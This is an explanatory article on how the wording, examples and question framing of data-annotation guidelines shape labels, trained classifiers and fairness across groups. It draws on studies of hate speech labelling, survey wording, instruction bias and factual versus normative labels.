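# How the wording of annotation guidelines affects model bias and fairness across groups

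## What annotation guidelines are and what "bias across groups" means

Annotation guidelines are the written instructions that people follow when they label data for machine learning. They contain a question, definitions, rules, worked examples and a set of answer options. In supervised learning, the usual way to build a classifier, a model learns to reproduce the labels that annotators gave to examples, such as "toxic" for a comment or "tumour" for a scan. The annotators used to be people, but developers now also use language models, which receive the guidelines as part of their prompt. In either case, the guidelines determine much of what a label means. Two teams that define "hate speech" differently can end up labelling different things under the same name.

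A difference in guideline wording becomes a question of fairness when it affects some groups more than others. A slightly broader definition of "offensive" will lead annotators to label some harmless posts as offensive. If most of those posts come from speakers of one dialect, a model trained on the labels may continue to flag those speakers' posts. Researchers have evidence for parts of this process, but few have traced it from the wording to the outcome for particular groups.

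### From guideline to moderation decision

*Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) gave 917 paid annotators in the United States guidelines that define hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a targeted group, or that the writer intends as derogatory, humiliating or insulting to its members. The guidelines add that a post about someone else's hate speech may repeat the hateful terms without being hate speech itself. One worked example is a tweet that asks why nobody boycotts the American football team then called the Redskins, and describes the name as racist. The tweet contains a hateful term, but under this rule the correct label is "offensive language" alone. Without the rule, an annotator who went by the slur could easily have ticked "hate speech" as well.

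Kern and colleagues collected three labels per tweet under each of five versions of the task. For each version, they built a training set of 2,250 tweets with 6,750 labels and kept 750 tweets for testing. They then fine-tuned BERT, a language model already trained on large amounts of general text, by adjusting its internal weights so that its output came closer to the labels. BERT never received the guidelines, so their wording could affect the model only through the labels.

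The study ended with a classifier that scores new posts for hate speech. A platform using it would choose a threshold and hide, remove or send for human review any post that scored above it. Moderators would see the score but not the guidelines' sentence about context, which may have determined whether the model gives low scores to posts that quote slurs in order to criticise them.

Every part of the guidelines could have been different:

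| Part | In this case | A possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the tweet contain hate speech? | Would the people it mentions feel insulted? |
| Definition | Hatred towards a group, or intent to insult its members | Drop the reference to intent |
| Rule | Discussing someone else's hate speech does not count | Leave the rule out |
| Examples | Tweets with slurs against Black, disabled and Asian people | Add a writer who uses a slur for their own group |
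| Answer options | Hate speech, offensive language, neither | Add "unsure", or use a five-point scale |

Parts of the guidelines can also contradict each other. The same guidelines define offensive language as highly offensive language that falls short of hate speech, so by definition a tweet could not be both. Yet annotators could choose both labels, and one worked example has both. Kern and colleagues adapted the definition from an earlier project with mutually exclusive categories. They disliked that restriction and removed it, but the definition seems to have kept it. If one annotator follows the definition and another follows the example, they will label the same tweet differently even though both followed the instructions.

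Answer options matter too. Participants quoted in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) struggled to get ratings other than 4 or 5 on five-point scales about social media posts. One YouTube survey addressed this with a single unfavourable option, "not good", and four favourable ones, up to "absolutely outstanding".

Guidelines are only one part of the annotation instrument, which is everything a team uses to collect labels, including the screen layout, question order and response format. Kern and colleagues kept the definitions and examples fixed and varied the screens and question order, so their results concern those parts of the instrument rather than the wording of the guidelines.

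### Why wording could matter

Opinion surveys are the reason to suspect wording in particular. In 1941 the pollster Donald Rugg compared two questions about public speeches against democracy. As *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* recounts, 75% of respondents opposed the speeches when asked whether to allow them, but only 54% did when asked whether to forbid them. The answers differed by 21 percentage points even though not allowing a speech means the same as forbidding it.

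Interest in such experiments then faded. The sociologists Schuman and Presser (1977) took them up again in *Question Wording as an Independent Variable in Survey Analysis*, and blamed the lapse partly on the odd items that earlier researchers had tested. Their 1981 book was among the studies that confirmed the forbid/allow effect. *Wording Effects in Survey Research Using Meta-Analysis to Explain the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry* (2010) pools the experiments since 1940 and reports a quite large average effect, with huge variation from question to question. Rugg's 21-point figure therefore can't be applied to other survey questions, let alone to a labelling task.

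Replacing "allow" with "forbid" in a question might change the attitude that people call to mind, or it might change how they turn the same attitude into a "yes" or a "no". Two experiments in *The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry*, on environmental issues and on ethnic groups, suggest that both verbs tap the same attitude but people express it differently on the answer scale. One proposed reason is that people want to be surer before they endorse a ban. If labelling works the same way, two annotators who see the same degree of offence in a post may still label it differently, because different wordings have led them to draw the line in different places. Only the labels of posts near the line would change.

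Wording can also affect the thinking itself. *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* found, in three experiments with a total of 655 participants, that people who read arguments for and against a proposal changed their minds more when the issue was whether to forbid it than when it was whether to allow it.

The source that Kern and colleagues cite gives little support to the common claim that opinions are more sensitive to wording than facts. If true, the claim would make hate speech annotation especially sensitive to wording. But in *Separating Interviewer and Sampling-Point Effects*, Schnell and Kreuter (2005) studied how interviewers, rather than question wording, influence answers, and the earlier comparisons of attitude and factual questions they review have conflicting results. They expect the largest effects where a topic is unfamiliar or the respondent has no firm answer in mind.

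Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, draw a more useful distinction between factual and opinion questions. Rewording a factual question can change the answers, often a great deal, but usually because it changes a definition, such as whether a kitchen counts as a room, and an analyst can see why. Answers to opinion questions sometimes change when nobody can find any change in the question's content. Kalton and Schuman also describe a mixed type, the judgement question, which asks people to evaluate a fact instead of measuring it, such as whether there is street noise in their neighbourhood. "Does this tweet contain hate speech?" looks much like a judgement question, so its wording can probably affect answers in both ways.

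Two of the survey findings bear directly on how guidelines are written. First, people may ignore a definition. A check on the 1966 sample census of England and Wales found that one householder in six had reported the wrong number of rooms, and the investigators attributed this mainly to people using their own idea of a room instead of the official definition. Second, wording can affect what comes to mind. According to *The Science of Asking Questions* (Schaeffer and Presser, 2003), a respondent who reads "health practitioners" may think only of physicians, and when a researcher adds examples to clarify a concept, people search their memories for those examples.

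For fairness, the size of the average shift matters less than whether it is the same across groups. Survey analysts distrust the raw percentages from a single question, but they have often compared men with women, or young with old, on the assumption that any distortion from the wording affects both groups equally and cancels out. Kalton and Schuman consider this assumption often reasonable but sometimes wrong. When Schuman and Presser asked people what they valued in a job, men chose pay and advancement from a list more often than women did, but the difference disappeared when people answered in their own words. In another experiment, the order of two questions about driving standards changed the answers only of respondents aged 45 or older.

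### Three meanings of "bias"

People who discuss biased labels may have any of three things in mind.

A *systematic shift* is a change in the labels as a whole, such as when annotators call more posts offensive under one wording than under another. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) treats each label as a measurement, the sum of the item's true label, an error due to the item's difficulty, an error due to the annotator's stable habits, and situational noise such as fatigue. That sum has no separate term for guideline wording. If every annotator works from the same text, a shift that the wording causes in everyone's labels looks the same as a difference in the true labels, and detecting it requires a second version of the guidelines.

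A *difference between annotator groups* means that groups of annotators, divided for instance by gender or politics, label the same material differently.

*Unequal treatment of affected groups* concerns the people who write the posts, appear in them or are affected by the decisions. Leslie, Rincón and colleagues (2023) distinguish direct from indirect discrimination in *AI Fairness in Practice*, an Alan Turing Institute workbook. Direct discrimination is worse treatment because of a protected characteristic such as race. Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule that looks neutral disproportionately harms one group, and their example is a job advertisement for native English speakers. Annotation guidelines would have the same kind of effect if they never mentioned dialect but led annotators to flag more harmless posts in African American English (AAE, a dialect common among, but not limited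 to, African Americans).

Each of the three can occur alone. Suppose that 100 posts come from writers in group X and 100 from writers in group Y, and that 20 posts in each group are offensive by an agreed standard. Half of the annotators are women and half are men, and each annotator labels all 200 posts. The table gives the percentage of posts that annotators label offensive.

| Case | All labels | By women | By men | Posts from X | Posts from Y |
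|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Systematic shift only | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Annotator groups differ only | 20 | 25 | 15 | 20 | 20 |
| Affected groups differ only | 20 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 10 |

A new wording could do all three at once, but a study that finds one of them has not shown the others. In the last row, a researcher who compared women's labels with men's, or checked the overall percentage, would see nothing wrong.

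### Measures of fairness and agreement

The figures in the table are *positive rates*, the share of items that receive the label in question. *Demographic parity* means equal positive rates across groups. The last row misses it by 20 percentage points, with rates of 30% for group X and 10% for group Y, while the row above meets it with 20% for both.

The positive rate, or share of items labeled positive, depends on the question annotators were asked. After hundreds of wording experiments, Schuman (2012), in *Comment on David Moore's "What Single Polls and Their Marginals Tell Us (Or Not!)"*, objects to treating poll percentages as a literal picture of public opinion. Similarly, "30% of posts are offensive" in a dataset means that 30% are offensive under that dataset's guidelines.

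The *false positive rate* is the share of items that get the label among those that should not. Group X has 80 harmless posts. If annotators flag all 20 of its offensive posts and 10 harmless ones, its false positive rate is 10 out of 80, or 12.5%. If the 10 flagged posts from group Y are all offensive, its rate is zero. Demographic parity and equal false positive rates are different criteria. If 30 of X's posts and 10 of Y's were offensive, a perfect classifier would violate demographic parity even though both groups' false positive rates would be zero.

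The false positive rate depends on who decides which posts are harmless, and in practice this is often other annotators using the same guidelines. Suppose they also label the 10 harmless posts from group X as offensive. The test data then have 30 posts from X labeled offensive and 70 labeled harmless. A classifier that flags those 30 matches every label, so its false positive rate falls from 12.5% to zero, even though it still flags the same 10 harmless posts.

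*Kappa* measures agreement between annotators, corrected for the agreement that chance alone would bring. With *p*ₒ for the observed agreement and *p*ₑ for the agreement expected by chance, it is

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Suppose two annotators label 100 posts. Both call 20 offensive and 60 harmless, so they agree on 80%. They disagree on the other 20, with each annotator calling ten of them offensive. Each therefore labels 30% of posts offensive, and they would agree on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58% by chance. Kappa, which adjusts agreement for chance, is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. High kappa doesn't guarantee fairness, because annotators who all flag the same 10 harmless posts from group X agree perfectly on those posts.

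### The four links

To show that the wording of guidelines makes a model unfair to some group, a researcher has to establish four things:

1. The change in wording changes the labels.
2. The changed labels change the model.
3. The model's errors change.
4. The errors change unequally across affected groups.

A change in guideline wording may not affect the training labels, the model's error rate, or the gap between groups. If the new wording changes one of three annotators' labels but the majority label stays the same, a team that trains on majority labels will have the same training set. If the labels do change, the retrained model may make ten new mistakes and correct ten old ones, and so keep the same error rate. And if the false positive rate rises from 5% to 8% for every group, the model is worse, but the gap between groups hasn't changed.

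A full test would randomly assign annotators to two versions of the guidelines, have them label the same posts, train the same kind of model on each set of labels, and compare the errors for each group against the same fixed standard. Kern and colleagues did much of this, but they varied the screens and question order rather than the wording, and they did not compare affected groups. Chew and colleagues cite earlier work to say that labelling errors can lead to fairness disparities, but their own analysis is of the labels. Evidence for the whole chain from wording to group disparities therefore has to come largely from combining separate studies, which assumes that the labels, models and groups in one study behave like those in the next.

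## Single words and examples in the instructions

Some guidelines ask people to write data instead of labelling it, such as a question about a passage, a caption for a photograph or one side of a conversation. A phrase can then pass from the guidelines into the data. Suppose the guidelines for writing questions give three examples that all start with "how long". Writers take the examples as a sign of what the team wants, so they fill the dataset with "how long" questions. A model trained on this dataset gets few examples of questions that start with "what was the duration of". Its test score may not reveal the weakness, because the same writers usually produce the test questions.

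When a pattern in the guidelines reappears in the collected data, researchers call it instruction bias or guideline bias. Teams write guidelines to influence people, so *Guideline Bias in Wizard-of-Oz Dialogues* (Hansen and Søgaard, 2021) reserves the term "guideline bias" for unintended effects.

Annotators have less opportunity to copy from the instructions when they label text than when they write it. An annotator who chooses between "hate speech" and "neither" cannot add words to the post, although an example may change which posts the annotator thinks the label covers. Most of the evidence on single words and examples comes from writing tasks.

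### The word "like" in conversations about films

Hansen and Søgaard studied CCPE-M, a set of spoken conversations about users' taste in films. A trained person played a digital assistant and typed questions, software read them aloud, and the user answered by voice. The assistants' guidelines were 324 words long. Twenty of those words were forms of "like", and more than half of the sentences contained one. The assistants then used "like" in their first turn in 72% of the conversations. When they did, 58% of users used the verb in their first reply.

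These counts don't prove that the guidelines were responsible. "Like" is the ordinary English verb for the subject, and the paper gives no figure for users whose assistant avoided it. Hansen and Søgaard therefore ran a small experiment in which crowd workers imagined answering a question about the films they "like", "love" or "prefer". They collected 40 answers for each verb and found that people were significantly more likely to use a verb if it had appeared in their question. This supports the claim that the assistant's wording affects the user's reply. Nobody tested whether the guidelines affect the assistant's wording by giving assistants guidelines without "like".

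Hansen and Søgaard tested the word's effect on models by training classifiers to recognise whether a user's sentence expressed a preference, and whether it was for a film, a genre or a person. They then replaced 219 uses of the verb "like" in the test sentences with expressions at least as strong. The table gives the results for BERT as F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's detections that are correct with the share of true cases that it finds. A perfect score is 100. The last column is for a second BERT model, for which they had also replaced some uses of "like" in the training data.

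| Test data | Original training data | Training data with varied verbs |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 79.1 | 78.7 |
| "love" | 78.8 | 78.9 |
| "was incredibly affected by" | 75.0 | 77.4 |
| "have as my all time favorite movie" | 74.4 | 76.9 |
| "am out of this world passionate about" | 73.8 | 78.2 |
| Sentences from Reddit | 65.9 | 67.5 |

The paper's headline figure, a drop of 5.3 points when a synonymous phrase replaces "like", comes from the longest phrase, which few people would use about a film. Replacing "like" with "love" lowered the score by only a quarter of a point. Part of the larger drops may therefore be due to long or awkward wording rather than to the absence of "like". However, at most 219 of the 1,033 test sentences changed, so all the new errors fell in about a fifth of the data, and the averages understate how much worse the model did on those sentences.

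The second model helps separate the two explanations. Hansen and Søgaard gave each "like" in its training data a 20% chance of being replaced by one of six thesaurus phrases, such as "get a kick out of". None of these phrases appeared in the altered test sentences. With 401 replacements, the model regained 4.5 of the 5.3 points. Some of the loss evidently came from reliance on "like", though practice with wordy phrases of any kind might also have helped.

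The Reddit test used 211 sentences from discussions about films, and only 15 of the sentences contained "like". BERT scored 13.2 points lower on this test than on the original, but the tests differed in many ways besides the verb. The Reddit comments were typed rather than spoken, and 28% of the sentences expressed no preference, compared with 53% in the CCPE-M test set. Varied training data recovered only 1.6 points, which suggests that "like" explains a small part of the gap.

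Hansen and Søgaard also looked at the order of instructions, using conversations about booking cinema tickets from the Taskmaster-1 dataset. The dataset's creators had used two sets of guidelines that listed the film, the city and the cinema in different orders. Speakers mentioned the film before the city in 75% of conversations when the guidelines listed the film first, and in 57% when they listed the city first. The order of the other two pairs hardly changed. Speakers named the film before the cinema in 88% of conversations under one set and 86% under the other, and the city before the cinema in 90% and 92%. The order of the guidelines seems to have mattered only where speakers had no strong habit of their own. Hansen and Søgaard did not test whether it affected a model.

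### Examples with the same opening

A single dataset may not be typical. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2023) looked for the same process in 14 language-understanding benchmarks, shared tests that developers use to compare models. Crowd workers had written the items, mostly questions, from instructions that contained about eight examples on average.

For each benchmark, the researchers read the instruction examples and noted every recurring sequence of two or more words. They merged sequences with similar meanings or many words in common, and chose the most frequent as the dominant pattern. In the part of the MC-TACO benchmark about how long events last, all three examples contained "how long did". The researchers widened this to "how long" plus any auxiliary verb and found that pattern in 87.6% of the collected questions. Across the 14 benchmarks, the dominant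 pattern covered 72.7% of the instruction examples and 60.5% of the collected data.

Some of the patterns are so common that they would turn up anyway. For several benchmarks, the pattern was "what" followed by an auxiliary verb, as in "what is" or "what did". Parmar and colleagues reply that benchmarks for similar tasks have different dominant patterns, and that each resembles its own instructions. They also had graduate students write questions from the instructions for MC-TACO and for Quoref, a benchmark about who or what a passage refers to, with and without the examples. The share of duration questions that used "how long" was 68% with the examples and 38% without them. For Quoref's pattern, "what is the name", the shares were 32% and 8%. The test had only ten participants, but it directly varied whether the instructions included examples. More than half of the "how long" questions might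 have appeared without any example to copy.

Larger trials had similar results. In *Democratizing AI* (2018), crowd workers wrote questions whose answers a model would predict. Workers who had seen an example about savings asked for a number in 60% of their questions, compared with 25% for workers who had seen no example. Examples also had a benefit, as raters judged 67% to 68% of the resulting questions objective, compared with 59% without an example. Removing every example to avoid copying may therefore make the data vaguer.

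Instructions also affect what people leave out. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, collected captions for the same 100 photographs under four sets of instructions. When asked only to describe the image, people counted objects in 23 of 100 captions and said what was absent in two. When the instructions asked for counts and positions, 38 captions counted objects, but only three mentioned an absence. When the instructions asked for absences as well, 52 captions mentioned one.

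### What models learn from the patterns

Parmar and colleagues split seven of the benchmarks into questions with the dominant pattern and questions without it. They trained models either on only the questions with the pattern or on all the questions, and tested them on both kinds. The table gives average F1 scores for two sizes of the language model T5 on the six benchmarks where both were tested.

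| Model | Training questions | Test questions with the pattern | Test questions without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | Pattern only | 52.6 | 44.0 |
| T5-base | All | 53.2 | 48.0 |
| T5-large | Pattern only | 54.5 | 50.0 |
| T5-large | All | 54.8 | 53.4 |

The seventh benchmark, DROP, tests numerical reasoning about passages, and its pattern is "how many" followed by a word such as "yards" or "touchdowns". A specialised model trained only on such questions scored 75.7 on them and 31.8 on the rest, which the paper reports as a 58% drop relative to the first score. The same kind of model trained on all the training questions scored 76.0 on the pattern questions and 78.9 on the rest, so the gap slightly reversed.

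The rows for all questions are closer to ordinary practice, since people don't normally discard questions that lack the pattern. They show a gap of about five points for the smaller T5 and just over one for the larger. Even those gaps may exist because questions that don't fit the pattern are harder. Size did not help every model. BART, another language model, scored about 10% lower on questions without the pattern in both sizes after full training. All of these models are tiny by current standards, and the results may not carry over to much larger ones.

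Kamath and colleagues tested the model step only indirectly. They fine-tuned a vision-language model on a dataset with 39% counting examples, the same share as in their captions, but took those examples from an existing collection. The model's score on a counting test rose from 49.8 to 54.4, compared with 50.7 after fine-tuning on an equally large dataset with 7% counting examples.

Language models that write training data can copy from instructions too. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave three models the instructions that crowd workers had followed for SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. For each starting sentence, the writer composes three others about the same scene: one has to be true, another could be true or false, and the last has to be false. The prompt's example of a sentence that might be true contained "someone" and "catch". In the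 data from Llama 2, almost all of the 4,092 uses of "Someone" and 95% of the 622 uses of "catch" were in sentences labeled as ones that might be true.

A classifier can use such words to predict the label without the starting sentence. BERT models given only the second sentence predicted the correct label for 86% to 96% of the machine-written pairs, compared with 72% of the human-written ones. The example can explain only part of this. GPT-4, for instance, kept writing that people were "swimming in a pool" when it had to produce a false sentence. Proebsting and Poliak used only one prompt, so their study cannot show how much a different example would have changed the results.

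### When annotators only choose labels

Hansen and Søgaard describe a hypothetical case in which guidelines for annotating grammar dwell on one rare construction. Annotators may then agree unusually well about that construction and label others by analogy with it. Examples in hate speech guidelines might have a similar effect. If every example contains a slur, annotators could start to treat slurs as the test for hate speech and miss hostility in polite language.

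There is little direct evidence for this. In *Improving Annotation Quality*, a dissertation on how people label data, Beck (2025) warns that guidelines can anchor annotators and lists the number and choice of examples among task designers' decisions. The studies Beck cites examine the benefit of having guidelines and the effect of how designers formulate them, but they don't test a change of examples alone. The percentages from question-writing tasks therefore can't be used to estimate how many labels a new example would change.

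### Could this put some speakers at a disadvantage?

If a model relies on one way of saying something, it may serve people who say it differently less well. Suppose that *p* is the share of a group's film preferences that contain the word "like". A model detects a share *r*₁ of the preferences with the word and *r*₀ of those without it. If these two rates are the same for groups X and Y, the difference between the groups in the share of preferences detected is

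(*p*ₓ − *p*ᵧ) × (*r*₁ − *r*₀).

In a hypothetical example, if group X uses "like" in 60% of its preferences and group Y in 30%, and the model detects 90% of preferences that contain the word and 70% of those that don't, it will find 82% of X's preferences and 76% of Y's. The gap disappears if both groups use the word equally often or the model detects preferences equally well without it.

The first condition for a gap, that groups choose different words, is plausible. *A World of Difference* (2017) reviews research in which word choice varied with gender, age, occupation and region. The second, that these choices affect the model, is more doubtful for common alternatives, since "love" barely affected BERT. Speakers whose usual expressions are rare in the model's training data would be most at risk.

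Studies of dialect give that guess some support. In *VALUE* (2022), models trained on standard American English performed worse on most tasks when researchers converted the test sentences into African American English. In *EnDive* (2025), five language models were generally less accurate on dialect versions of reasoning tests, although GPT-4o mini did better on the Indian English version of one set of mathematics problems (92.1% against 88.9%). *Idiom Understanding as a Tool to Measure the Dialect Gap* (2025) tested 111 models on two sets of regional French expressions and attributes the difficulty to regional vocabulary rather than syntax. None of these studies traces a dialect gap to annotation guidelines, and a model could acquire such a gap from the general text it was first trained on.

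No published study appears to have measured whether instruction bias leads to unfairness, so the link remains an inference. Hansen and Søgaard note that Bender and Friedman raised the possibility of demographic bias in guidelines in 2018, but without a way to detect it or a dataset that showed it. Neither Hansen and Søgaard nor Parmar and colleagues broke down model errors by speaker group. Proebsting and Poliak found gender stereotypes in the machine-written sentences, which linked women with baking and shopping and men with boxing and football, but they never varied the instructions, so the stereotypes cannot be attributed to the wording. Researchers could test the link directly by collecting film conversations under two sets of guidelines, one that repeats "like" and one that varies the verb, and comparing how well the resulting models perform for speakers of several dialects.

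## Asking for a feeling, a fact or a rule violation

A team that wants to identify hateful posts can ask annotators for their own reaction ("Do you personally feel this post is hateful?") or ask them to apply someone else's definition ("Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?"). It can also ask whether the text has a certain feature ("Does this post contain obscene language?") or whether it breaks a rule ("Does this post break the forum's rule against obscene language?"). The answers to any of these questions may appear in the dataset under the heading "toxic", which doesn't show which question was asked.

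Replacing one of these questions with another is a bigger change than repeating a verb or adding an example, because it changes the annotator's job.

### Personal views and shared criteria

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) named the first two approaches. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own views, while in prescriptive annotation they all apply one view set out in the guidelines. A company that wants a classifier to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive annotation. A researcher who studies how opinions about hate speech vary needs descriptive annotation.

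Disagreement means different things under the two approaches. Suppose 12 annotators call a post hateful and 8 do not. If the team asked for personal views, the split shows how those 20 people see the post, although a few may have misread it. If the team asked them to apply a standard, it has a problem to fix, because either some annotators misapplied the standard or the guidelines don't make clear how to label the post.

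To show the contrast, Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 annotators in the United Kingdom to three groups of 20. Everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The kappa in the table is Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two annotators.

| Question | Other instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | Disregard what other people might think | 73.9% | 0.20 |
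| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Disregard your own feelings; detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | One-sentence definition: abusive, and aimed at a protected group or its members | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Asking about criteria instead of feelings did not by itself make people agree more. The third group was also asked about criteria but had only a short definition, and its members agreed no more than the people who gave personal views. The two groups also showed no systematic difference in which posts they disagreed about. Annotators with only a short definition apparently filled the gaps with their own opinions.

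The experiment doesn't quite isolate the effect of the detailed guidelines, because the second group also read a sentence telling them to disregard their feelings and the third group did not. That sentence could explain part of the rise from 0.15 to 0.78, though it seems unlikely to explain all of it. Röttger and colleagues also chose unusually hard posts, all of which had split an earlier set of annotators two to one, so the gap would probably be smaller in a dataset full of clear cases.

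Agreement can rise without any change in how many posts get the label. The paper doesn't report positive rates, but they can be estimated from its figures. With two answer options, chance agreement in Fleiss' kappa is *p*² + (1 − *p*)², where *p* is the share of all labels that are "hateful". Solving for *p* gives about 20% for the personal question, 17% with detailed guidelines and 20% with the short definition, or else 80%, 83% and 80%, because swapping the two answers doesn't change the formula. If the same answer was rarer in all three groups, the detailed guidelines moved the positive rate by only about three percentage points, though they may still have changed which posts received the label.

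Other projects have reached high agreement with detailed criteria, but their comparisons are weaker. Hou (2024), in *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity*, had two people label 400 tweets using an open question about whether each was toxic or offensive, and two others label the same tweets using a scoring scheme. Kappa was 0.52 for the first pair and 0.75 for the second. But the first pair were a marketing student and a linguistics student, while the second were two linguistics students trained in the scheme, so the criteria may not explain the whole difference. For *HateDay* (2024), a dataset of tweets from a single day, annotators repeated their training until a chance-corrected agreement score reached 0.7. All three annotators then agreed on 93.4% of the tweets, but raw agreement was likely to be high because most tweets on an ordinary day are plainly not hateful.

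Both approaches raise the question of whose view counts. Whoever writes prescriptive guidelines has to choose one view, and Röttger and colleagues warn that the choice may neglect marginalised people if they have no part in it. Outsiders can at least read the guidelines and object. With descriptive annotation, the result depends on who the annotators are, and readers often can't find out. The survey *Web(er) of Hate* (2025) found that 78 hate speech datasets, more than half of those it covered, don't report annotator demographics, and that 48 settle disagreements by simple majority. Majority voting makes sense if all annotators were meant to apply the same rule, but it discards the minority's opinions if annotators were asked for their own.

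*Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026) proposes looking at why annotators disagree before choosing between the approaches. If the criteria are vague, the team can tighten them. If a post really supports several readings, the team can keep several labels for it.

Even personal questions can get different answers depending on whether they ask if something is "offensive to you" or "offensive to anyone." Similarly, a prompt can ask a language model for the right answer or ask it to predict what people would say.

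### The same features, with and without a rule

A content policy usually lists features that posts are not allowed to have, so it seems reasonable to ask annotators only whether those features are present and let a computer apply the policy. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this gives the same labels as asking people directly whether an item breaks the policy.

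The researchers wrote four simple codes, each with three forbidden features, and collected 2,000 images or comments for each code. In the factual condition, participants answered yes or no for each feature without seeing the code. If a participant answered yes for any feature, the researchers counted that as a violation label. In the rule condition, participants read the code, said whether the item violated it, and then ticked the features that justified their answer. Twenty people labelled each item in each condition.

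Balagopalan and colleagues call the first kind of label "descriptive" and the second "normative". By "descriptive" they mean that the label describes an object, not that it records a personal view, so "factual" is a less confusing term.

| Dataset | An item breaks the code if it | Average gap per item | Extra violations from factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | shows a lot of skin, has text or pictures, or includes short shorts or a short skirt | about 10 points | under 8 points |
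| Meal | is high in sugar, has much fried food, or lacks a full serving of fruit and vegetables | about 20 points | 15–20 points |
| Pet | shows a dog that is large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking | about 20 points | 15–20 points |
| Comment | is negative about a trait such as race or religion, threatens someone, or is obscene | about 10 points | under 8 points |

The third column shows the average gap regardless of direction, and the fourth shows the net change. If factual questions raise one image's violation rate by ten points and lower another's by ten, the average gap is ten points and the net change is zero. The often-quoted range of 8 to 20 percentage points, from *Study: AI models fail to reproduce human judgements about rule violations* (MIT News, 2023), refers to the average gap, which was smallest for clothing and largest for dogs.

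The two conditions differed significantly for 37.8% of individual meals but only 3.5% of individual comments. The share was 63% among meals on which at least a fifth of the factual labels disagreed with the rest. The researchers had picked items in which at least one feature was arguably present, so ordinary material would probably contain fewer items with a significant difference.

### One dog, two labels

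In an invented example that follows the study's procedure, 20 people in the factual condition label a photograph of a shaggy, medium-sized dog with its mouth open. Five tick only "large", four only "not well groomed" and three only "aggressive". The code forbids all three features, so 12 of the 20 factual labels (60%) count as violations, even though no more than a quarter of the participants ticked any one feature.

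Another 20 people read that the building doesn't accept large, badly groomed or aggressive dogs. Eight of them, or 40%, say that this dog breaks the code. A system that goes by the majority would ban the dog based on the factual labels but let it stay based on the normative ones.

Under the any-feature rule, a doubtful tick on any one of the 12 features is enough to count as a violation. This can't be the whole explanation, because people in the rule condition were applying the same any-feature rule. They also ticked 11 of the 12 less often. That comparison is imperfect, since they ticked features as reasons for a verdict they had just given, and those who had found no violation had little cause to tick any. To check whether the order mattered, Balagopalan and colleagues asked for the features before the verdict on part of the data, and the share of violation verdicts did not change significantly.

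They suggest that people attach different costs to mistakes in the two conditions. Calling a medium-sized dog large is a small error of description, but evicting it does harm. Suppose an annotator thinks the dog is large with probability *q*. A wrong "yes" costs *a* and a wrong "no" costs *b*. Answering "yes" has the lower expected cost when

*q* > *a* / (*a* + *b*).

If both mistakes are equally bad, the annotator says "yes" when more than 50% sure. If a wrongful ban is three times as bad as a missed violation, the annotator needs to be more than 75% sure. Someone who is 60% sure would then tick "large" but find no violation. Researchers have offered much the same explanation for the forbid/allow effect in opinion surveys.

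This explanation fits the results, but the study did not test it directly. The researchers did rule out a simpler explanation, that the labels differed because people who know the rule also know the setting. A skirt may look shorter, for example, when one pictures an office. A third group answered the factual questions with a description of the setting, such as clothes for an office or school, but no rule. Their labels still differed from the normative ones. For comments, the description raised the share of items with a significant difference from about 4% to 10%. Asking whether an item complied with the code, rather than whether it violated it, made no significant difference.

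Participants joined whichever condition had a batch of work open, so assignment was not strictly random, although the difference remained after the researchers controlled for age and gender. The conditions also differed in the question, the presence of a rule and the number of judgements. The study therefore measured the combined effect of these differences, and its results can't show what would happen if a team changed only "contains" to "violates" in its guidelines.

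### What the models learned

Balagopalan and colleagues then trained models on each kind of label and tested both on new items with normative labels. They used the image model ResNet-50 and the small language model ALBERT. In all four datasets, the models trained on factual labels were less accurate and had higher false positive rates.

To gauge the size of this effect, the researchers damaged the training data in other ways until accuracy fell by the same amount. This took 20% to 40% random noise in the labels, or the removal of 50% to 95% of the data. Models like these, which have already learned from large collections of images or text, can often lose much of a small dataset before they get much worse, so the second range is weaker evidence of a large effect. A comparison with model size is easier to interpret. On comments, replacing ALBERT with the larger BERT improved accuracy by 2.1%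 when both learned from factual labels, while keeping ALBERT and switching to normative labels improved it by 5.5%. Results for comments varied a good deal between training runs, and some of the differences were not statistically significant.

The form of a question can affect what a model learns even when the task doesn't ask whether someone broke a rule. Pyatkin, Yung and colleagues (2023), in *Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations*, had people label how 1,200 pairs of sentences were connected. One group inserted a linking word such as "consequently", and another wrote a question about one sentence that the other sentence answers. The methods favoured different relations, and models had more trouble transferring between the two methods' labels than between kinds of text. The researchers varied the task design rather than the wording, and each method had its own pool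 of workers.

### Should factual labels train a model that judges violations?

Balagopalan and colleagues argue that developers should not rely only on labels that report features when they build a system to enforce a rule. Such a system is supposed to decide as people would if they applied the rule. People who apply the rule give different answers from people who only report features, and a model reproduces whichever answers it learned from. Developers should therefore ask annotators whether each item breaks the rule, or at least test the system against some judgments of that kind.

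The argument holds only if the verdicts are the right standard. The test labels in the experiment came from the rule condition, so the models trained on factual labels were bound to look too harsh if people were lenient when judging violations. If the researchers had tested against factual labels, the other models would probably have looked too permissive. The leniency may itself be a mistake. People may overlook clear violations because they feel sorry for someone, or give the benefit of the doubt only to people like themselves, and a model that relies only on the facts would avoid this.

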